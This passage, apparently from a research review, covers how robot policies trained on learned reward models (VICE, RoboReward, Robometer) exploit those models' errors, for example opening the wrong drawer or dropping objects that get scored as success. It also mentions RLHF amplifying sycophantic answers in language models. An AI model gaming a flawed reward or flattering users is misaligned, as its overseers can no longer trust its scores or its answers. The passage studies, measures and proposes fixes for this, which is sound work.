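Singh and colleagues made the method practical for a real arm by asking a person for labels during training. At fixed intervals, the program selects the image recorded since the last query that the classifier gives the highest probability of success. The person says whether it shows success, and the program adds the labelled image to the training data and trains the classifier on it before the robot continues.

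The more usual rule in machine learning is to request a label for the image about which the classifier is least certain. The researchers tried this rule and found that it did not work very well, because the aim is to eliminate false successes, not to classify every image accurately. Suppose the classifier gives one image a success probability of 0.97 and another 0.5. Labelling the second would probably do more to refine the classifier's boundary, but the policy receives a reward of −0.03 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so training steers it towards the first. If the first image shows a failure, labelling it corrects an error that the policy is about to exploit. If it shows a success, the classifier gains an example of something rare early in training.

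Dandapanthula and colleagues similarly recommended checking answers that a trained language model might come to favour. The robot's program does not have to predict such cases, because the policy produces them. The rule does little to find successes that the classifier scores too low, but those errors do not reward the policy for failing.

Singh and colleagues tested the queries alone, an updated version of VICE alone, and the two together. Each method started with 80 success images per task. The updated VICE takes its failure examples from all the stored experience instead of only the latest attempts, so a trick the policy no longer uses can still serve as a negative example. The success rates come from ten trials of each trained policy.

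| Real-robot task | Training time | Queries | Plain classifier | Queries alone | VICE alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The draping result is the best evidence here that false successes had caused the plain classifier to fail. Labeling fifty of the highest-scoring images from about 25,000 steps raised success from 0% to 100%. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of those labels may have identified new successes instead of correcting errors. The ten trials also tested only one trained policy, so they don't show how reliably training produces a good one. In simulation, where the researchers repeated training five times, each remedy alone gave very uneven results,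 while the combination was much more consistent.

In the combined method, every stored image already counts as a failure, so the program ignores the answer "no" and adds an image to the examples of success only when the person answers "yes". The automatic failure labels train the classifier to reject misleading images, and the "yes" answers keep it from also rejecting new kinds of real success.

The researchers also smoothed the classifier by training it on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. They were concerned that small changes in the input could sharply change the neural network's output, making the reward hard to learn from. Blending greatly improved performance on the simulated door and ball tasks but slightly reduced it on pushing. It may also flatten narrow false peaks in the reward, but a wide region of misleading images could remain.

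### General reward models

A classifier like this has to be retrained for each task. General reward models avoid that by starting from a vision-language model and taking the task from an instruction. *RoboReward* trained two such models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score a complete attempt from 1 to 5. Most of the 45,000 scored attempts in the training data came from recordings that consisted largely of successes. To create failures, the researchers paired the video of a success with a different instruction, or ended the video before the robot had finished.

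These artificial failures show a competent robot doing the wrong task or stopping too soon. A policy in training fails in other ways, such as dropping an object just beside its target, so the question of where the failures come from is still open.

In simulation, *RoboReward* found that more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 over three tasks. Policies also learned faster from progress scores than from a learned yes-or-no reward. The correlation would be expected if most errors simply weaken the learning signal, but it does not rule out a model with good average accuracy and one error that a policy can exploit, the case Fluri and colleagues described.

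Liang and colleagues trained Robometer partly on real failures. Nobody had to score these failures, because the model learned from pairs of videos to pick the better attempt. It also learned to assign zero progress to a robot doing the wrong task, and to lower its score when a reversed video showed the robot's work being undone.

They then compared Robometer with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model by using each to train a real robot arm to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The arm's starting policy, π0, succeeded in 20% of attempts, and training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes. A second experiment had two stages, putting a toy corn cob in a pot and then putting on the lid. The counts in the table are from training on the bowl task, and the success rates are from 20 trials afterwards.

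| Reward model | True reports of success | False reports of success | Final success, bowl | Final success, corn and lid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% | 70% |

About 88% of RoboReward's reports of success were false. It often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. During training, each step before success earned −1 plus the model's score, which lay between 0 and 1, and a reported success ended the attempt. A robot that picked up the wrong object could therefore get a high score and also avoid the penalties for the remaining steps.

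Even so, the policy trained with RoboReward improved from 20% to 55%. The false reports slowed or limited learning, but they did not lead the robot to abandon the task. The counts are totals for the whole run, so we cannot tell from them whether false reports became more common as training went on. Many may have come from mistakes that π0 was already making. All 18 of Robometer's reports were correct, but with so few reports, its true error rate could still be as high as about 15%.

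The corn task looks more like exploitation. The starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often scored this five out of five, which moved the robot on to the second stage, the lid. The basic penalty was two points per step in the first stage and one in the second, so a false success halved the penalty. After training, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. We could confidently call this exploitation only if such drops had become more frequent, but Liang and colleagues do not report how often they occurred before and after training.

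They also trained policies for another arm on fixed recordings of good and bad attempts. A policy trained this way may learn to prefer a recorded failure whose score is too high, but it cannot try new movements and collect rewards for them. RoboReward's scores still helped little more than a simple reward at the end of each success, partly because they were often high for poor attempts. Policies trained with Robometer's scores succeeded about 2.4 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. Errors in a reward can therefore reduce a robot's success even when it cannot search for more of them.

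The large difference between the two models during training would have been hard to predict from a test on recorded attempts. On 100 recordings from a similar arm, Robometer scored 0.81 at detecting failures and RoboReward 0.74, on a scale where 1 means no missed failures and no false alarms. During training, one model reported 45 false successes and the other none. The test does not correspond exactly to the models' reports of success, because the tasks were different and the models detected failures from changes in their scores over time.

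### A stricter threshold

An engineer can also reduce false successes by requiring a higher confidence score from the reward model. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to answer whether a video showed a success. They found that its direct answers were too often "yes", so they accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. They compared this threshold with the direct answers on 40 attempts they had labelled by hand.

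| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes or no | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The share of accepted attempts that were real successes rose from 65% to 83%, but the model now missed more than half of the successes. In the earlier formula, α fell from 0.68 to 0.45 and β from 0.44 to 0.11. The difference between α and β grew from 0.24 to 0.34, so the stricter rule gave a stronger signal despite the extra misses. These figures are rough because they come from only 40 attempts.

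Missed successes did little harm in Guo and colleagues' work because a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow from a robot's actions, generated most of the attempts. It produced 500 per task in each round, and the policy learned to imitate those that passed the threshold, along with real successes. After two rounds, the policy's average success rate over five kinds of task had risen from 46% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a policy that imitated only real successes. Guo and colleagues did not repeat this training without the threshold, so it is unknown how much the threshold contributed to the improvement.

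A higher threshold reduces ordinary errors, but it could make an exploitable one worse. Suppose the policy sometimes fails in a way that the reward model always assigns a success probability above 0.8. If the policy imitates whatever passes, each round multiplies the ratio of this failure to real successes by 1/α. This factor is about 1.5 with the direct answers and 2.2 with the threshold, which discards more of the real successes. Such an error has little time to grow in two rounds, but it might grow much more in a long training run.

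The world model could also produce false successes, and Guo and colleagues corrected it much as VICE corrects a classifier. After training only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 failed interactions. When they added the policy's own attempts to the training data, this fell to 1 of 20, but the number of successful interactions it wrongly predicted as failures rose from 2 to 4 out of 30.

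### Whether fresh labels can keep up

FAR AI expects that a policy may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it. A more optimistic view is that the reward model only has to be right about what the current policy does and might do after a little more training, rather than about every possible image. If the policy starts to exploit an error, people will see examples among the attempts they label, and the next version of the reward model will score them correctly. Each batch of labels makes it safe to train a little further. Engineers end up using the policy, not the reward model, so errors that the policy never reaches do no harm. On this view, a fragile reward model mainly means that people have to supply more labels, and larger models have so far tended to need fewer.

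Sceptics reply that the number of labels could be very large. Suppose a failure can vary in 20 independent ways, each with two options, such as which side the arm is on or whether the gripper is closed. A few dozen labels may be enough if the reward model learns from them how each feature matters, but if it has to learn every combination separately, there are 2²⁰ of them, or about a million. At that point, people might as well reward the policy directly and do without the reward model. Deliberately training networks on adversarial examples has made them more robust but has not removed their vulnerability, and it is unclear why labels collected during ordinary training would do better. Sceptics also worry that rewarding a bad behaviour even briefly could change the policy in ways that later corrections fail to undo.

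The robot results support the optimistic view for short training runs on a single task. Singh and colleagues needed at most 75 answers, and their robots learned all three tasks. The RoboReward run on the bowl task produced only 51 reports of success, so the person who already had to be there to reset the scene could have checked every one.

But labels did not achieve this alone. When the robot used queries without automatic failures, it fully learned only one of the three tasks, and 75 answers were not enough for the bookshelf. The combined method needed so few answers because it also used thousands of the robot's own images as failures, which took no human time. The searches were also short, at most about 25,000 steps each. In Go, where adversaries could search for much longer, repeated retraining never produced a program that withstood a new attack. The robot studies stopped once the task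 was learned, so they do not show whether further training would have uncovered another error.

They also don't show how the number of labels grows with the number of tasks. If each new task needs about 50 labels, a thousand tasks need 50,000, which is a lot of work but possible for a company. The sceptical view would gain support if longer training required more labels per task, or if correcting one trick did little to prevent similar ones.

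One proposal would address the worry about lasting effects from reward errors. After a period of training, people would label the new policy's attempts and correct the reward model. The engineers would then return the policy to its earlier state and repeat the training with the corrected model, moving on only when the labels and the model's scores agreed. The final policy would keep nothing it had learned from the errors found this way. The additional training and labels needed, compared with the usual method, would indicate how much extra work the reward model's weaknesses cause.

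All of this depends on people answering correctly, and the people who judged the grasping illusion did not. Someone standing beside the robot can look at the mug itself, but someone answering remotely who sees only the reward camera's image may have no more information than the classifier.

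## A controlled test in which a robot learned to open the wrong drawer

The counts by Liang and colleagues did not show whether training made RoboReward's false successes more common. To measure this directly, Luo and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately on a learned reward and on the true outcome, then compared how often the resulting policies acted on the wrong object.

### The drawer experiment

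In the main task, a simulated arm faces a cabinet with three drawers and has to open the middle one. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot has pulled that drawer more than 20 millimetres further out. In most of the other failures, the robot makes little progress on anything. The labels come from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the reward models never receive.

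The starting policy was a diffusion policy, which produces each short series of movements by refining random noise in steps. It had learned from demonstrations, without a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

Luo and colleagues then trained the robot by reinforcement learning. The reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of the attempt, based on eight camera frames and the instruction. They froze Robometer, so nobody corrected its errors during training. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of 54 millimetres. Everything else was the same, including the 5,040 practice attempts per run. Without the control, an increase in wrong-drawer failures might only mean that practice makes a robot pull harder on whatever it touches.

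The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five runs each for Robometer and the true signal and three for the others.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues later added three runs each for Robometer and the true signal. All eight Robometer runs increased wrong-drawer failures more than any of the eight control runs did, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The rise in success was also less impressive than it looks, because about half of it across the eight Robometer runs came from attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer as well as the middle one.

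The published recipe, which Liang and colleagues used on their real arm, ends an attempt once Robometer's success probability exceeds 0.6. All 18 of the successes it detected on the real arm were correct. On recorded drawer attempts, the same threshold classified 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures as successes. The results may differ between the two tasks because a bowl looks unlike the objects around it, while the drawers differ mainly in position.

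The effect was smaller in a second drawer layout. Training on Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures by 3.8 points, while training on a version of the true signal lowered them by 1.6 points. This test is less clean because the starting policy had already trained on both reward models. But Luo and colleagues repeated the same 512 test conditions before and after training, and found that most new wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had previously failed in other ways. Over five runs, 189 of these other failures became wrong-drawer failures and 302 became successes. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes.

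### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues tested the policies from the first layout on a real arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 with each group of trained policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

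The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25), so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. Because all the training took place in simulation, the trials show that the learned behaviour carried over to a real cabinet, but not that a robot would learn it from a real camera. Robometer's scores for videos of the starting policy suggest that a robot could, since wrong-drawer failures averaged .59 and successes only .34. The average for all trials was .10.

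### Why the reward model looked accurate

Engineers often judge a reward model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random scoring gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts.

The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, a share of 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was .539 for successes against these and .914 for successes against the rest, so

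0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850.

The margin of error on .539 includes 0.5, so Robometer barely distinguished the right drawer from the wrong one, if at all. The overall AUROC could hardly have shown this, because it would still have been about .76 even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success. In the second layout, Robometer ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes more often than not (.372), yet its overall AUROC was .813.

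Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore not enough, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also argues. The policy's success rate, the other figure engineers usually watch, was rising too, so it didn't reveal the problem either.

Luo and colleagues traced the error by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so its scores did depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction was "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (.75) than those that had opened the top one (.60). RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. Apparently, both models detected that a drawer had opened but didn't connect the instruction to a particular drawer.

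Robometer was trained partly on videos paired with the wrong instruction. Many of those pairs probably combined quite different tasks, so a model could reject them without working out which of two similar objects the instruction meant. Luo and colleagues recommend adding failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the scene. *Position* (2026) argues that robot reward models need examples of bad behaviour, and similarly warns of attempts that seem to make progress but break an unstated requirement.

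### How training reweights outcomes

Robometer's average score was .64 for successes and .61 for wrong-drawer failures. Both outcomes became more common with training, not just the higher-scoring one, and a standard formula explains why.

Write τ for a complete attempt, π₀ for the starting policy and r(τ) for the reward. Suppose training solves

maximize over π: E[ r(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), with τ drawn from π.

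KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] over the new policy's attempts. It is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy favours attempts that used to be rare. The number β is the price of moving away from the starting policy, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. The solution is

π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) e^(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_β.

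Each attempt's probability is thus multiplied by its exponentiated reward and then rescaled. If outcome c had probability p₀(c) before training, its new probability is

p_β(c) = p₀(c) × M_c / M,

where M_c is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's attempts with that outcome, and M is the average over all its attempts. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so

p_β(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean reward for c − mean reward overall)/β].

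Under weak optimization, an outcome therefore becomes more common exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. In the drawer task, the overall average was only .32 because most attempts were failures with low scores. Successes averaged .32 above that and wrong-drawer failures .29 above it, so the formula predicts that both will become more common at nearly the same relative rate, even though Robometer scored wrong-drawer failures slightly lower.

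As a rough illustration, we can give every attempt the average score for its outcome and set β to 0.5. The other failures must have averaged about 0.18 to produce the overall figure.

| Outcome | Average score | Share before training | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | .61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | .18 | 69% | 47% |

Luo and colleagues did the full calculation, using the score of each of the 512 attempts and choosing β so that the average reward rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures. The measured increases over all eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. An exact match would be surprising, because training limited the size of each update instead of adding this penalty. Training could also change the robot's movements, whereas the formula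 only makes existing movements more or less common.

The same reweighting can occur in language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives it for answers that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, these answers become more common if they score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues' formula for a judge's rare errors is another special case, but their β measures the strength of training, so it corresponds to 1/β here.

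The result of strong optimization depends less on average scores than on which outcome gets the highest ones. Luo and colleagues saw this in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In one run on Robometer, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Training on the true signal produced 54 successes, so the restricted policy could do the task. An engineer would have noticed this drop in successes, unlike the wrong-drawer failures that grew alongside success.

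### When two outcomes compete directly

In the second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy mostly selected a cube by its position rather than its colour. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the robot usually reached for the same place and stacked the other one. It therefore stacked the decoy instead of the target, and training had to favour one position or the other.

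With a decoy of nearly the same red, Robometer also scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong stacks only if the decoy stood in the second position. In that layout, it raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% of attempts, whereas training on the true signal eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, training on Robometer reduced wrong stacks from 18% to zero and raised success to 88%.

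A third layout returned the decoy to the second position but alternated between the near-red cube and a blue one, which Robometer distinguished from the target much better. Because the policy chose the same position whichever decoy was present, the researchers expected the combined scores to favour the target. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, even with the near-red decoy, which had greatly increased them when the robot trained with it alone.

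These results are the best evidence for the mechanism because the reward model and starting policy stayed the same throughout, and moving or recolouring one cube changed whether the error grew. The comparison group also matters. In the swapped layout, wrong stacks averaged .52 and all attempts .34, so the drawer rule would have predicted that the error would grow. The correct comparison was with successful stacks, which averaged .73.

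### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's attempts, so an engineer can apply it before any training. The engineer runs that policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, the formula predicts that training will make them more common. One training run used 5,040 attempts, but the formula needed only 120 to 512, few enough for a person to label from video when no simulator is available.

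Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies. The comparison score in the table is the average over all attempts in the drawer task and over correct stacks in the stacking task. They made the predictions in the two rows marked with an asterisk after training, and the other seven before it. The re-rendered reward is their repair, described below.

| Task and reward | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
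|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer* | .61 | .32 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second layout, Robometer* | .70 | .34 | increase | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | increase | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | increase | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | .19 | .27 | no increase | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | .67 | .55 | increase | 20% → 69% |
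| Stacking, decoy in first position | .52 | .73 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | .45 | .67 | no increase | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | .01 | .55 | no increase | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct when judged against the control runs. The small rise in the fifth row, for example, was the same as with the true signal. But the nine results are weaker evidence than nine independent successes would be, because once Robometer had increased wrong-drawer failures, it was a fair guess that another reward model with the same blind spot would too. Choosing the comparison group also requires knowing how the policy behaves, and an engineer with a new task could choose the wrong group.

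The check predicts whether failures will rise or fall, but not by how much. RoboReward-8B's scores differed by .16 and the recipe's by .07, but wrong-drawer failures rose about equally with both. In the restricted experiments, Luo and colleagues compared predicted and measured amounts across 26 settings. The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of .89 for wrong-object failures. But they had set β from the reward increase each run achieved, so an engineer could not have made these predictions in advance.

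A more serious limit is that the check covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. An outcome that never appears in 512 attempts could still have a true rate of up to about 0.6%. If the drawer policy had such a failure at that rate and Robometer always scored it 1, the rough calculation above suggests that training would raise its share to only about 2% with β at 0.5, but to about 44% with β at 0.1. The check is therefore more reliable for short or cautious training than for a long search.

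### Putting the other objects back

If a wrong-drawer failure gets its high score because a drawer has visibly opened, hiding that drawer's movement should remove the high score. Luo and colleagues tested this in the simulator. After each attempt, they restored the simulator state behind each of the eight frames, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the new frames with the original instruction. The procedure needs no outcome labels and no change to Robometer.

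The average score of the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures fell from .61 to .19, while the average for its successes hardly changed, from .64 to .61. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the true signal. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often. Wrong stacks disappeared in the stacking layout where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%.

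Two controls support the explanation. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem on either task, so the new images alone do not explain the improvement. Training with a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, cut successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the original 88 successes.

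The repair stops rewarding the robot for moving other objects, but it also hides any harm the robot does to them. If the arm knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new frames would show the glass upright. The repair also would not expose a fake grasp, in which the misleading object is the one the instruction names. And it requires a simulator that can restore and redraw the scene, so it cannot directly correct a reward for a robot that trains in the real world.

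An alternative is to train a classifier on labelled outcomes. On the second drawer layout, Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, then multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's. Success rose by 15.5 points instead of 8.4, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase. A classifier trained on human labels might do the same for a real robot, but each task would need its own.

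These findings come from two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward, and one hardware task. The researchers built the scenes around a tempting wrong object, so the size of the effect does not indicate how often it would occur in ordinary robot training. In the first drawer layout, the policies trained on Robometer still failed in more than 70% of simulated attempts. It is unclear whether longer training on Robometer would have kept increasing both outcomes or eventually favoured one.

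### Whether the wrong drawer is an adversarial input

A person watching the video would see a robot competently opening a drawer and would have to remember the instruction to notice Robometer's error. This is very different from the faint noise that makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The error also doesn't depend on one precise motion, since many slightly different pulls open the same drawer, and the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven. Training only had to make this existing mistake more common. It didn't have to find a strange image that fools Robometer, so the experiment is weak evidence that it could have found one.

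Some definitions, such as Gilmer and colleagues' broad one, would still count these videos as adversarial. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", counts his own unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag as one because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. Training likewise searched among the robot's possible behaviours and produced more of those that Robometer scored wrongly.

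The wrong drawer also resembles a less familiar kind of adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes changes to an input that alter the correct answer but not the network's output. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, though some classifiers still label it a 3. Opening the upper drawer instead of the middle one changes the correct answer from success to failure, but it lowered Robometer's average score only from .64 to .61.

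However, Tramèr and colleagues require the change to be small. Without a limit, anyone could take a picture of an 8, find a different digit that the network also labels 8, and call it an adversarial example, and the term would cover every ordinary mistake. Videos of two different drawers opening differ by far more than 20 pixels, so on this view Robometer simply misclassified a common type of failure.

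Definitions written for reward models can be narrower too. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for responses that get a high reward despite being low in quality and unlike the model's training data. Wrong-drawer failures may not meet the last condition, since robot recordings often show drawers opening. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction for language models, between high-scoring text that looks reasonable to a careful reader and text that anyone would recognize as gibberish. Opening the wrong drawer is like the first kind.

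The two answers are easier to reconcile if the error is considered separately from how often it occurred. Robometer scored wrong-drawer attempts incorrectly before any training, so the error was an ordinary one. The 10.9-point increase came from a search for high scores, and the control runs show that practice alone would not have produced it. If an adversarial example is an input chosen by search to make a network give a wrong output, only the additional wrong-drawer attempts qualify.

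The distinction matters in practice because labelled examples should correct an ordinary error, while an adversary may respond by finding another one. In the second layout, adding the success classifier prevented the increase in wrong-drawer failures, and success rose more than with Robometer alone. No new exploit cancelled the gain, at least within 40 rounds of training, so the wrong-drawer failure looks more like a gap in Robometer's training data than the first in an endless series of exploits.
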